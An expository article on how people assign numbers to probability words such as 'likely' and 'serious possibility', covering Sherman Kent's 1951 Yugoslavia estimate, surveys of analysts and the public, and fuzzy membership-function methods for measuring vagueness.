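# How people turn probability words and survey answers into numbers

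## What it means to turn a word into a number

People describe most chances and amounts in words. A doctor calls a side effect rare, a forecaster calls rain likely, and someone filling in a questionnaire says they exercise "often". To act on such a word, people have to attach a quantity to it, and they attach very different quantities to the same word. Psychologists have measured these quantities for more than eighty years. *Processing Linguistic Probabilities* (Budescu and Wallsten, 1995) traces the work back to a 1944 paper on words for frequency.

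A *probability word* is a word or phrase that states how probable something is without a number, such as "likely" or "a small chance"; researchers call this a "verbal probability expression". A *quantifier* is a word for how much or how often, such as "few" or "sometimes". The *numerical translation* of either is the number, or range of numbers, that a person gives when a researcher asks what it means. *Response options* are the fixed set of answers a survey question offers, and they are included here because most of them are words too.

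### Kent and the "serious possibility"

Sherman Kent ran into the problem in March 1951, while working on the CIA's Board of National Estimates. He chaired the Board from 1952 to 1967, according to the foreword to his collected essays, *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* (1994). The Board oversaw National Intelligence Estimates, papers that give senior officials the joint view of the American intelligence agencies. The twenty-ninth assessed the chance that the Soviet Union or its East European satellites would invade Yugoslavia, a communist state that had broken with Moscow, in 1951. A later CIA briefing paper, *Yugoslavia*, contains the full conclusion. The estimators set out three ways the Kremlin might be reasoning, admitted that they could not tell which was right, and concluded from the satellites' military and propaganda preparations that an attack "should be considered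 a serious possibility".

Kent (1964), in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalls that a few days after the estimate appeared, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean "very considerably lower" odds. Kent then asked the other members of the Board, all of whom had agreed to the wording. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20. He and Max Foster, a lawyer on the Board, found this more disturbing than the misunderstanding with the State Department, because the Board might have spent five months agreeing on sentences without agreeing on what they meant.

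Kent wrote this account thirteen years later. He doesn't list the members' answers or give a figure for the State Department's reading. But the drafts the CIA has since released fit his account, because the adjectives change between drafts and no odds appear. The 13 February draft of the CIA's *NIE-29* (1951) said the possibility of an attack "cannot be overlooked". The CIA's revised *NIE-29* (1951), dated 20 February, called it a "serious possibility", and the CIA's *NIE-29 Yugoslavia Suggested Revision, Conclusions* (1951), dated 2 March, called it "a real possibility". The final text went back to "serious". On 4 May, the CIA's *Review of the Conclusions of NIE-29* (1951) concluded that events did not warrant the conclusion that an attack would take place in 1951, but also that they gave "added emphasis" to the serious possibility of one. A reader who had taken "serious possibility" to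 mean 20 percent in March could not have worked out what it meant in May.

Kent and Foster tried to define probability words with a table. They first attached odds to eleven phrases, but gave that up because the evidence did not justify such fine distinctions and readers would not have recognized them from the words. They then started from the numbers and allowed only five steps between impossibility and certainty.

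| Phrase | Chance | Give or take about | Resulting range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6% | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | 12% | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10% | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | 10% | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5% | 2–12% |

The table has no phrase for chances between 12 and 20 percent or between 60 and 63 percent. Kent also did not keep strictly to his own figures. He counted "unlikely" as a synonym of "probably not", which the table puts at 30 percent, but his note to readers explains "unlikely" as a chance of about one in four. Another estimator in the same office, Smith, restated Kent's rules some five years later in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* and gave "probable" as 60 or 65 percent, near the bottom of Kent's range and well below his 75 percent.

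The table came with a rule that "possible" and its relatives "must not be modified". Kent wanted to keep "possible" for things that are neither certain nor out of the question and whose odds nobody can estimate. In a ten-horse race, he wrote, it is possible that any horse will win, even the one with three legs. But that horse's odds can be estimated, and they are overwhelmingly bad. An estimator who writes "serious possibility" adds an adjective that implies odds to a word meant to signal that none are available. Kent knew that ordinary speakers also use "possible" for a low chance, somewhere under 40, 30 or 20 percent, and he disliked it. Photo-interpreters used "possible" for roughly what he called "probable", and "probable" for what he called "almost certain".

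Verbs also caused problems. The office had come to treat "we believe" as meaning "probable", so "we believe it likely", read literally, works out to 75 percent of 75 percent, or 56 percent. Those odds are worse than 3 to 2, but the writer meant 3 to 1. Kent thought only "likely" should count.

Kent never got the table adopted. Some colleagues pinned it to their walls and others laughed at it. He called the opponents he took most seriously the "poets" and his own side the "mathematicians". The poets held that a writer on speculative matters can convey only a general sense, and that fixed meanings give language a false precision. Their best argument was that many readers are also poets and will miss a carefully calibrated word. Kent conceded this but added, "I am not reconciled; I deplore it." When the CIA reprinted the essay, its editors noted that his efforts "did not prevail".

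Kent's idea still had some influence, which *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) traces. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, printed his table inside the cover of its estimates, and in January 1976 it put percentages into some of its reports. It surveyed 750 readers, and most of the 128 who replied liked the percentages. The practice faded within a few years, after the officials who had pushed for it left. By the early 1980s a senior estimates officer thought that the poets were back on top. *Verbal Probability Expressions* (Kesselman, 2008) found no consistency in the words analysts chose across 58 years of estimates. Since 2005 the estimates have carried a box explaining their vocabulary, and in 2014 officials proposed an adaptation of Kent's table for all the agencies. Many organisations now have such lists, but they vary greatly and researchers have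 tested only a few, according to *Improving the Communication of Uncertainty in Climate Science and Intelligence Analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017).

### Ways of asking what a word means

Kent had used two of the standard methods. When he asked his colleagues for the odds behind a phrase, he was going from word to number. In this method, the researcher supplies a phrase and the respondent writes down the one figure that fits it best. When he built the five-step table, he went from number to word. Here the researcher supplies a probability, sometimes as a picture such as a spinner with part of its disc coloured, and the respondent picks or rates phrases for it. The third common method goes from word to range, and the respondent gives the lowest and highest probabilities the phrase could stand for.

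The choice of method affects what a researcher can learn. A single figure doesn't show the range of probabilities a person would use the word for. Asking for the figure twice doesn't help much, because a different second answer may come from carelessness as easily as from vagueness in the word. Asking for a range shows that vagueness, but the answer depends on how strict the respondent is about what counts as fitting. Budescu and Wallsten suspect that people simplify the task when they can. In two earlier studies that allowed respondents to answer with a range, few did, perhaps because they reported only the value that fitted best. When respondents are given a number and asked for a word, the result depends on the phrases available. It may also differ from their translation in the other direction, since someone who translates "likely" as 70 percent may still prefer "a good chance" when shown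 70 percent.

Budescu and Wallsten describe the most direct test of how far the methods agree. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz gave 115 people all three tasks, with 18 phrases and 19 probabilities running from 5 to 95 percent in steps of 5. For every pair of tasks they compared, the average correlation was above .85. These correlations are reassuring about group results because they concern how answers spread over the whole group, but they do not show that one person's "likely" would come out the same in each task. People also differed widely from one another in all three tasks, and later studies have measured those differences in detail.

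### Where the imprecision lies

The number people give for a probability word may vary for reasons that have little to do with the word. Budescu and Wallsten, building on a scheme Zwick and Wallsten proposed in 1989, distinguish imprecision in the event, in the uncertainty about the event, and in the report of that uncertainty, using a weather forecast as their example.

An event can be precise or vague. "The temperature at noon will exceed 75°F" is precise, because on any day it either does or does not. "Noon will be warm" is vague, because although nobody would call 35°F warm, some temperatures between the clear cases are warm only to a degree.

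A person's uncertainty can be vague even when the event is precisely defined. The test is to compare the chance of the event with shares of a fair spinner cut into N equal sectors. The uncertainty is precise if, even for large N, the person can say which two neighbouring shares the chance falls between. After enough test flips of a coin, someone might place the chance of heads between 49 and 50 sectors out of 99. A forecaster thinking about 75°F at noon might refuse to choose between neighbouring tenths but be willing to say that the chance lies between three fifths and four fifths. That interval is all the forecaster knows, and it need not contain an exact figure that a better question would bring out.

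The forecaster can then report the uncertainty as an exact number, an interval, a rounded number ("about 70 percent") or a phrase. "There is a good chance that the noontime reading will be above 75°F" combines a precise event, vague uncertainty and a vague report, and it sounds natural. "There is a 70% chance that the temperature at noon will be warm" sounds wrong, because the 70 percent has to be the chance of a definite set of outcomes and "warm" does not specify one. If the chance of passing 70°F is 85 percent and the chance of passing 80°F is 40 percent, the figure for "warm" depends on where warmth begins. Budescu and Wallsten call such a probability meaningless. That is a little strong, since a forecaster could have a private cut-off in mind, but the listener would have no way to know what it was.

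From this they conclude that a report can be no more precise than the uncertainty behind it, and the uncertainty no more precise than the event. People often put an exact figure on a loose opinion, so this is false as a description of how they talk. Analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency complained of this practice in the 1970s. According to Marchio, they feared that a percentage would make a hunch seem more precise than it was. The ordering is more plausible as a limit on what the figure can mean, and it fits Budescu and Wallsten's further assumption that nearly all reports of uncertainty, including numbers, are somewhat vague to the people who give and receive them.

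The scheme also shows a weakness in the 1951 story. "An attack on Yugoslavia in 1951" is a fairly precise event, apart from borderline cases such as a large border raid. The uncertainty was very vague, since the Kremlin might not yet have decided anything, and the report was vague too. So when one member of the Board said 20 to 80 and another 80 to 20, they may have disagreed about the phrase, the Soviet Union, or both. A member who thought an attack very probable could have signed "serious possibility" because it did not rule his view out. Kent asked what odds they had had in mind, but we can't tell from their answers which kind of disagreement it was. Experimenters can separate the two by showing everyone the same spinner or by asking about a phrase with no particular event attached.

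### Imprecise opinions and precise actions

A person with a vague opinion may still have to do something definite. Budescu and Wallsten assume that people keep their opinion vague for as long as they can and narrow it, possibly to a single value, when a task requires it. In their words, "one can have imprecise opinions, but one cannot take imprecise actions."

They assume this without claiming to have proved it, and they propose how the narrowing works. Suppose that for some person "a good chance" fits 70 percent perfectly (a fit of 1), fits 60 and 80 percent fairly well (0.75), and hardly fits 50 or 90 percent (0.2). To act, the person drops every value whose fit is below some threshold, say 0.5, and then settles on one of the rest, with a probability proportional to its fit. This person would settle on 70 percent four times in ten, and on 60 and 80 percent three times in ten each. The same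 person hearing the same phrase will therefore act differently from one occasion to the next.

People behave somewhat like this. In an experiment on bids for gambles, each person's bids varied more when a phrase described the chance of winning than when a number did; the variance was 2.44 times as large. A second experiment tested the mechanism. Ten people chose repeatedly between two gambles with the same prize, one of which showed the chance of winning on a spinner while the other described it with a phrase. The experimenters then measured how well each phrase fitted each probability for each person, and looked for a single threshold per person that would reproduce the choices. For nine of the ten, predicted and observed choice rates differed by .01 on average. Budescu and Wallsten call this support good but limited. The group was small, and nobody had yet established what makes a person's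 threshold high or low.

Budescu and Wallsten count telling other people one's opinion among the actions that narrow a vague opinion. But a speaker who is free to say "a good chance" can pass the vagueness on intact. The opinion has to narrow when the choices are fixed, as they are in a survey question with set response options. Budescu and Wallsten left questionnaires out of their review, though they thought their ideas would carry over to other fields. Someone might put the chance of moving house next year at somewhere between 40 and 65 percent, and then get a questionnaire that offers "unlikely" and "likely". Neither answer is wrong. The respondent ticks one but might tick the other next week without having changed their mind, and the researcher who later turns the tick into a number has only that one answer to work from.

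## How much people differ over the same word

Kent could not tell whether his colleagues disagreed about the phrase or about the Soviet Union. Researchers have since asked people to put numbers on phrases that aren't tied to any event, and the numbers still differ widely.

*The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports Wark's 1960s survey of 240 intelligence analysts at the CIA, the State Department and the Defense Intelligence Agency, and 63 officers on policy staffs in the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. The analysts gave each of 41 expressions a chance from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, or marked it "Not Applicable" if they thought no number fit. Wark counted an expression as having an agreed meaning if at least 70 percent of the answers lay within 10 points of the most common one and fewer than 20 percent of respondents marked "Not Applicable".

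Sixteen of the 41 expressions passed Wark's test. For "almost certainly", 99 percent of the analysts answered within 10 points of 90 percent, and for "probably", 90 percent answered within 10 points of 75. The share was only 53 percent for "possibly" and 49 percent for "serious possibility", the phrase from the Yugoslavia estimate. The answers for "serious possibility" formed two separate peaks. The test was easy to pass because the form offered only tens. An analyst who thought "likely" meant 56 percent would have marked 60 and one who thought it meant 84 would have marked 80, and Wark would have counted both as agreeing with the most common answer, 70.

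The policy officers tended to give lower numbers than the analysts. For "highly likely", their most common answer was 80, while the analysts' was 90. In 1951 the State Department had also taken the Board's phrase "serious possibility" to mean a lower probability than the Board intended. In the survey, though, the policy officers' most common answer for that phrase was higher than the analysts', at 70 against 60. Few respondents were what Kent called poets, people who object to putting numbers on such words. Only one of the 303 held that no number suited any of the expressions, but Wark suspected that many who disliked the idea had not replied.

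Lichtenstein and Newman (1967), in *Empirical Scaling of Common Verbal Phrases Associated with Numerical Probabilities*, collected probabilities for 41 words and phrases from 188 people and judged the answers reasonably consistent. But in 1982 Ruth Beyth-Marom tested the staff of a professional forecasting organisation, who used probability words in their daily work, and found more disagreement. Each forecaster was fairly consistent, but the forecasters disagreed a good deal with one another. Their answers for "likely" ranged from 30 to 80 percent, according to *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*. When Beyth-Marom showed them the same phrases inside paragraphs from their own organisation's reports, they disagreed even more about most of them.

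People who work together still seem to differ over what the same word means. Tavana, Kennedy and Mohebbi (1997), in *An Applied Study Using the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, asked thirty analysts in one group at a Wall Street firm what 16 phrases meant in the group's internal messages. The analysts talked to each other every day, but their answers ranged from 5 to 45 percent for "unlikely" and from 54 to 85 percent for "probably".

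### Readings from 5,000 people

The range from the lowest answer to the highest depends on the two most extreme people, so it is a poor measure of how much ordinary readers differ. A large sample allows better measures. Adam Kucharski, a British epidemiologist, released one in 2026. As he explains in *CAPphrase*, each visitor to an online quiz saw ten pairs of phrases and picked the phrase in each pair that conveyed the higher probability, then typed a percentage for each of 19 phrases, shown in random order. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated averages and spreads from the answers of all 5,174 people. The table gives eight of the 19 phrases. The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the average.

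| Phrase | Mean | Standard deviation | Middle 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 94.0 | 5.8 | 90–99 |
| Likely | 72.6 | 10.3 | 60–85 |
| Probable | 71.4 | 12.0 | 60–85 |
| Realistic possibility | 57.0 | 20.5 | 25–80 |
| About even | 50.0 | 3.7 | 50–50 |
| Might happen | 40.0 | 17.7 | 15–60 |
| Unlikely | 19.0 | 11.3 | 5–30 |
| Almost no chance | 3.9 | 6.0 | 1–10 |

Kent's range for "probable", 63 to 87 percent, fits most of these people's answers. The answers also support his warning against adding adjectives to "possible". "Realistic possibility" had the widest spread of all 19 phrases, about twice that of "likely". According to Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, British official documents use it for a chance of 40 to 50 percent, but at least half of the people in the quiz put it at 60 percent or higher.

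A standard deviation is easier to picture as a gap between two people. If the readings of a word follow a bell curve, two readers picked at random will differ on average by 1.13 times the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 15 points, which is between the figures for "likely" and "might happen", the average gap is about 17 points, and about a third of pairs would differ by more than 20 points. The same rule gives an average gap of about 12 points for "likely" and 23 for "realistic possibility". It fails for phrases like "about even", because about four fifths of the sample typed exactly 50, so the answers don't follow a bell curve.

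### Averages agree better than people do

Some researchers have been much more optimistic than these figures would justify, mainly because they looked at averages. In *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, Mosteller and Youtz (1990) collected the average numbers people gave to 52 expressions in 20 studies of students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. The studies differed in questions, instructions and context, but for most expressions the averages varied only modestly. Meanings had also held steady over 20 years. Mosteller and Youtz thought the averages might serve as the basis of an agreed code.

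In *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities*, Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues (2022) pooled 21 studies published between 1967 and 2018 and analysed the 35 expressions covered by at least four of them. The pooled averages rise fairly evenly from 7 percent for "impossible" to 95 percent for "definite", and Vogel and colleagues describe a common consensus across studies. But for 29 of the 35 expressions, the studies' averages differed by more than sampling error would explain. The other six are weak evidence of agreement, because each was covered by only four studies, too few to detect any but large differences.

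Two people can read the same word very differently even when their groups' averages match exactly. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz (1989), in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, found that "likely" and "probable" came to the same number for their sample as a whole, and the table shows nearly the same thing 37 years later. Yet individual respondents' readings of "likely" ranged from 50 to 95 percent, as Vogel and colleagues note. Every group could average 70 percent and still contain that much disagreement. An average helps predict how a large audience will read a word, but it is little help in predicting whether a particular patient and doctor will read it the same way. Vogel and colleagues add that most people don't realise how differently others read these words.

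### Where readers agree and where they split

People agree most on phrases they place near 0, 50 or 100 percent. Budescu and Wallsten found this across the earlier studies, and the quiz shows it clearly. Near 0 and 100 there is little room to differ, while phrases such as "about even" and "even odds" practically state the number 50. People agree little on other phrases with averages near the middle. "Realistic possibility" averages 57 percent and "might happen" averages 40, but the answers for both are spread over most of the scale.

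Mosteller and Youtz singled out "possible" as the exception to their finding of stable averages, because it had distinctly different meanings for different people. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, describe people in such studies as split between readings near zero and readings near 50 percent. Kent had complained of a similar double use. The average of about 37 percent in Mosteller and Youtz's data falls between these two readings, so it represents neither group.

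The financial analysts in Tavana and colleagues' study put "possibly" at 24 percent on average, and none of them went above 50. Wark's intelligence analysts most often gave 50, but some of them may not have meant an even chance. Wark recorded a range as its midpoint, so an answer of 10 to 90 percent was counted as 50.

People usually place a negative probability phrase further from 50 percent than its positive opposite. Lichtenstein and Newman's respondents gave "quite likely" 79 percent and "quite unlikely" 11, rather than the 21 that would mirror it. Reagan and colleagues found the same for most of their pairs, and the only exceptions were expressions containing the word "chance". Kent's table shows the opposite pattern, with "probable" 25 points above 50 percent and "probably not" only 20 points below. Wark's analysts most often read "probably not" as 20 percent, ten points lower than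 Kent did.

Mosteller and Youtz proposed that adding a word like "very" to a probability word halves its distance from the nearer end of the scale. Under their rule, forming the opposite, as in "unlikely", also halves the distance but moves the word to the other end. If "likely" means 70 percent, it is 30 points below 100, so "very likely" should be 15 points below, at 85 percent. "Unlikely" should be 15 percent, and "very unlikely" 7 or 8 percent.

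The quiz answers test the rule on new people. From the average of 72.6 for "likely", the rule predicts 86 for "highly likely", and the actual average was 85. From the average for "probable", it predicts 14 for "improbable", and the actual average was 13. It does worse on "unlikely", predicting 14 when the average was 19. The averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 8 points less than 100 in the quiz and 15 points less in Mosteller and Youtz's data. The shortfall is real, but its size changes with the word and the sample. A researcher who scores "unlikely" as 100 minus the figure for "likely" would get 27 from the quiz data, 8 points too high.

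Petridis and colleagues also asked 19 language models, the systems behind chatbots, to give numbers for eleven such words. The models ranked the words in the same order as people did. Their answers for "possible" were again the least stable, and averaged about 51, against 37 for people. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger differences from people. For one model, GPT-4o, "very likely" came to 36 percent, against 85 for people. But this figure was calculated from how often the model's answers were right when it used the phrase, not by asking it what the phrase meant, so a low figure may only mean that the model was overconfident.

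### One probability, many phrases

People also differ in the words they choose for the same probability. In an experiment that Budescu and Wallsten describe, 20 people looked at spinners showing 11 different probabilities and said in their own words how likely each outcome was. They used 111 different phrases. In a later experiment, 40 people described 11 probabilities of drawing a coloured ball from an urn and used 148 different phrases.

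Part of this variety comes from people using many phrases for the same thing. Twenty people who judged 45 real events used more than 35 expressions each on average. But limiting the number of phrases did not lead people to choose the same ones. Researchers asked 21 people to build a personal vocabulary running from "impossible" to "certain". Each had to include those two words and "toss-up", and chose eight more phrases from a list of 64. Between them they picked 60 different phrases. Only eight phrases were chosen by more than five people, and 20 were chosen by just one.

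People use different sets of probability words, and what a phrase means for a speaker depends partly on what else the speaker might have said. Someone who uses "likely" for 70 percent and "a good chance" for 60 percent conveys information by choosing between them, but someone who never says "likely" may use "a good chance" for both. This makes the phrase harder to interpret, because the listener usually doesn't know which words the speaker was choosing from.

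### Do people merely use the number scale differently?

All the translations so far depend on people turning a phrase into a number, so the disagreement could come from how they use numbers rather than how they understand the phrase. Two readers might mean the same thing by "likely", but one writes 70 and the other 80 because the first avoids high numbers, just as teachers who agree about an essay can give it different marks.

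People also disagree about the order of the phrases, which differences in how they use the number scale cannot explain. Budescu and Wallsten asked people to rank phrases without using numbers and found pairs that some people ranked one way and others the opposite way. They also had people match phrases to spinners, again without numbers, and the part of the probability scale that a phrase covered varied considerably from person to person.

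Some of the difference between people comes from how they use the response scale. Vogel and colleagues cite a study that gave 23 expressions to British, Greek and Malaysian groups. The order of the expressions was fairly stable across the three groups, but the numbers differed considerably. In a French-language study, children and adolescents read sentences about a pupil's chances of passing the school year and marked the meaning of each on a line with no numbers on it. Some sentences used words like "doubtful" and others used figures like "one chance in four". The marks varied about as much for the figures as for the words. Since "one chance in four" has a fixed meaning, at least some of that variation must come from how the young people used the line. Adults may be more consistent, but any study that asks for a position on a scale will pick up some of this variation.

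An even split in a paired comparison doesn't show that people firmly disagree about how to rank two phrases. In Kucharski's quiz, the choices between "could happen" and "might happen" split almost 50/50. But the average readings of the two phrases were 39.7 and 40.0, so people may have seen no difference and picked one at random.

### Carelessness, rounding and who takes part

Some of the spread must be error. To check for consistency, Kucharski's quiz showed everyone the same pair of phrases at the start and end of the comparisons, with the order reversed. Some people chose a different phrase the second time. Some also picked one phrase as more probable than another and later gave it the lower number.

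A few misreadings can greatly inflate a standard deviation. In the quiz, "highly unlikely" has a standard deviation of 12.4, larger than that of plain "unlikely", which is odd for a phrase so near the end of the scale. Some people probably misread it as "highly likely". If one person in a hundred did so and typed 90, that alone would account for about two fifths of the variance (the square of the standard deviation). Similar errors may also help explain why "impossible" averaged 7 percent in the pooled studies, when Mosteller and Youtz found 1 percent.

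To deal with mistaken answers, Kucharski removed those more than four standard deviations from a phrase's average before his analysis. Thimons' figures, including those in the table, include the answers he removed. The rule removes answers from people who misread "highly unlikely", but it also removes any answer of 30 percent for "likely". At least one of Beyth-Marom's professional forecasters seems to have meant 30 percent by that word, so a single answer isn't enough to tell a mistake from an unusual opinion.

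Rounding explains little of the difference between people. More than half of the percentages in the quiz were multiples of ten, almost a third ended in 5, and one person in five rounded every answer. *Perception of Probability Words*, an earlier University of Illinois survey, shows the same habit, with 86 percent of its 2,091 answers ending in 0 or 5. But if everyone rounded to the nearest ten, this would add only about 8 to the variance for "likely", which is 106, so rounding doesn't explain why people differ by 25 points.

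The best way to separate error from real disagreement is to ask the same people twice. If the spread were all error, each person's second answer would differ from their first about as much as from a stranger's. Budescu and Wallsten list studies of army personnel, of psychology graduate students and staff, and of children aged 9 to 15 in which answers varied far more between people than within one person. So most of the spread in those groups came from differences in how people understood the words. The quiz asked for each number only once, so we can't tell how much of the spread in its answers was error.

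The quiz results may not hold for people who would never take one. With 5,174 answers, the average for "likely" has a sampling error of only about 0.3 points either way, but that applies only to the kind of person who took part. More than three quarters of those who named a country lived in the United Kingdom or the United States, and Thimons notes that the group was highly educated. Kucharski's analysis suggests that this mix matters little. Americans' estimates were about 1.03 times British ones, and those of people aged 55 to 64 were about 0.97 times those of people aged 35 to 44. Most of the disagreement was therefore between people of the same country and age.

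Interest in probability is harder to correct for, because everyone who took part presumably had some. Such people may agree with one another more than the public does. In one study that Budescu and Wallsten cite, physicians agreed more closely on what the words meant than parents of young children did. Of the 21 older studies that Vogel and colleagues pooled, seven set their phrases in a medical context, but only one questioned patients.

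## How vague a word is for one person

Even for one person in one situation, a probability word covers a range of probabilities. Someone who translates "likely" as 70 percent will usually accept the word for 65 or 75 percent too, but may hesitate over 55 or 90. That hesitation is a sign of *vagueness*, the lack of a sharp boundary between where a word applies and where it doesn't.

### A curve instead of a number

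Psychologists describe a vague probability word with a *membership function*, a curve that shows how well the word describes each probability from 0 to 1 for one person, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The idea comes from fuzzy set theory, a branch of mathematics in which something can partly belong to a set. Hersh and Caramazza (1976), in *A Fuzzy Set Approach to Modifiers and Vagueness in Natural Language*, applied it to the proposal that a word's boundary is a region where the word gradually stops applying. When a person translates a word into numbers, their best single figure lies at or near the top of the curve, and the range they would accept is where the curve is above zero. The curve also shows how quickly the fit falls off between its top and the ends of that range.

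A membership function can look like a bell curve of probabilities, but its values don't have to add up to a fixed total. A probability density spreads a total of 1 over the possible values, so making one value more probable makes others less so. With membership, "possible" could fit every chance from 20 to 80 percent perfectly, and a person who decided that it also fitted 85 percent would not have to lower the ratings for the other chances.

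The spread of answers across a group also doesn't measure how vague a word is for one person. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz drew curves that look similar to one person's, but theirs show the share of people who accepted each number for a phrase. Suppose that each of a hundred people applies "likely" to every chance above a sharp cut-off, and that the cut-offs are scattered between 51 and 75 percent. The share who accept the word will rise gradually between those figures, even though nobody is vague about it.

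To compare curves, researchers reduce them to a centre and a spread. Budescu and Wallsten use a measure of the centre that Yager proposed in 1981, the average of the probabilities weighted by their membership. Writing μ(p) for the membership of probability p and Σ for a sum over all the probabilities measured, the centre W and the spread V are:

W = Σ μ(p) × p ÷ Σ μ(p)

V = Σ μ(p) × (p − W)² ÷ Σ μ(p)

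V works like a variance, so its square root works like a standard deviation. Here is an invented curve for one person's "likely":

| Chance | Membership | Membership × chance | Membership × squared distance from W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.0097 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.0086 |
| 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.0004 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.0051 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.0130 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
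| Total | 3.0 | 2.16 | 0.0368 |

W, the centre of the curve, is 2.16 ÷ 3.0, or 0.72. V is 0.0368 ÷ 3.0, or about 0.012, and its square root is 0.11. W is slightly above the best-fitting value of 0.7 because the curve falls more slowly on the upper side. Budescu and Wallsten leave open whether W or the best-fitting value is the better single figure for a word.

If this person counts a chance as "likely" whenever its membership is at least 0.5, the word covers 0.6 to 0.8. A threshold of 0.3 would extend the range to 0.9, and a threshold of 1 would leave only 0.7. So two people with identical curves can report different ranges if one uses a higher threshold. Budescu and Wallsten suppose that a person uses the same threshold for every phrase in a given context, but they knew of no one who had tested this.

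### Comparing two spinners

Few people could say outright that a chance of 60 percent has a membership of 0.6 in "likely". Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986), in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, therefore worked the numbers out from comparisons. Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox (1987), in *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases*, used the same method with 20 graduate students. On each trial a screen showed a phrase above two spinners, discs coloured partly yellow and partly red, with no numbers. The student decided which spinner's chance of landing on yellow the phrase described better, then moved an arrow along a line towards that spinner, all the way if the phrase fitted it very much better and just off centre if it fitted only slightly better. Each phrase had six spinners, which made 15 pairs.

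The researchers turn each answer into a score between 0 (arrow in the centre) and 1 (arrow at the end of the line). The preferred spinner gets the score and the other gets its negative. In an invented example with three spinners, a person judging "likely" prefers 70 percent to 50 by 0.8, 70 to 90 by 0.6, and 90 to 50 by 0.2. Each spinner's value is its average score, counting 0 for a comparison with itself. That gives 0.47 for 70 percent, −0.13 for 90 and −0.33 for 50. The gaps between these values match the answers. For example, 0.47 is 0.8 above −0.33. Shifting and stretching the values so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1 gives memberships of 0 at 50 percent, 1 at 70 and 0.25 at 90.

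People's answers need not fit together this neatly. A set of values can represent them only if their order meets certain conditions, which measurement theory calls axioms. For example, if a person prefers A to B more strongly than D to E, and B to C more strongly than E to F, they must also prefer A to C more strongly than D to F. Someone moving the arrow at random would soon break such a rule. Wallsten and colleagues found that people met the conditions well, so a curve could sum up each person's answers.

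The comparisons determine the gaps between memberships but not where zero lies. If we add 0.1 to all six memberships in the invented curve for "likely", the gaps stay the same and W barely changes, from 0.72 to 0.725, but the spread V rises by about a quarter, to 0.015. Spreads calculated this way therefore depend on where the researcher sets zero, and small differences between them mean little.

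### Whether the curves predict anything

If the curves capture what a word means to someone, they should predict what that person does in other tasks. Wallsten and colleagues tested this by reversing the two-spinner task. They showed people a single spinner with two phrases and asked how much better one phrase described it than the other. Curves from the original task predicted these judgments satisfactorily. Budescu and Wallsten concede that this could be seen as a weak test because the two tasks are so similar.

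In a harder test, Jaffe-Katz, Budescu and Wallsten (1989), in *Timed magnitude comparisons of numerical and nonnumerical expressions of uncertainty*, timed people as they picked the higher or lower of two expressions, such as "likely" and "eighty percent". People compared numbers faster than words, and took longer when the two expressions were close together. The model in the paper assumes that a person first assigns each word a single value, then compares how far the two values are from the end of the scale. The comparison takes longer if the two curves overlap. According to Budescu and Wallsten, this model did 70 percent better than the older model it extended, which made no allowance for vagueness.

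Another test used one person's curves to judge another person's words. Forecasters described chances in their own phrases, and decision makers who bid on gambles supplied curves for those phrases. In 23 percent of cases, the phrase fitted the forecaster's intended probability perfectly on the decision maker's curve. In another 27 percent, it fitted less than perfectly but better than any other phrase the forecaster had used. Budescu and Wallsten call these results remarkable, given how many phrases the forecasters used. In the other half of cases, the decision maker's curves pointed to a different phrase, partly because of differences between people.

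### A quicker method

The two-spinner method is slow. Six spinners need 15 comparisons for each phrase, and eleven would need 55. Rapoport and colleagues tried direct rating, in which a student sees one spinner and one phrase and moves an arrow along a line to show how well the phrase describes the chance of yellow. The students used both methods, and also ranked the six spinners for each phrase from best described to worst. They repeated all three tasks a day or two later. For each task, the correlation between a student's answers in the two sessions averaged 0.86, so direct rating was as reliable as the two-spinner method.

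The curves from the two methods nearly always had the same shape, but direct rating made words look vaguer. Its curve lay above the two-spinner curve for 52 of the 100 combinations of student and phrase, and below it for only 11. The rankings, which involve no quantities, agreed slightly better with the two-spinner curves, with an average correlation of 0.88 against 0.82. Rapoport and colleagues thought the most likely explanation was that rating against an imagined scale distorts the answers a little, though they couldn't rule out that a phrase's meaning shifts with the question. They considered direct rating good enough for many purposes. Budescu and Wallsten and their colleagues used it in several later studies, so those studies probably overstate vagueness somewhat.

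### The shapes of the curves

Most curves have a single peak, rise throughout, or fall throughout. The table shows how many curves of each shape Rapoport and colleagues found. Each student has two curves per phrase, one from each method. In classifying the shapes, they allowed each curve one reversal of up to 0.10.

| Phrases | Rising | Falling | Single-peaked | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very probable, very likely | 17 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
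| Probable, likely | 17 | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| Rather probable, rather likely | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Possible | 6 | 3 | 22 | 9 |
| Rather improbable, rather unlikely | 0 | 7 | 12 | 1 |
| Improbable, unlikely | 0 | 16 | 21 | 3 |
| Very improbable, very unlikely | 0 | 19 | 1 | 0 |

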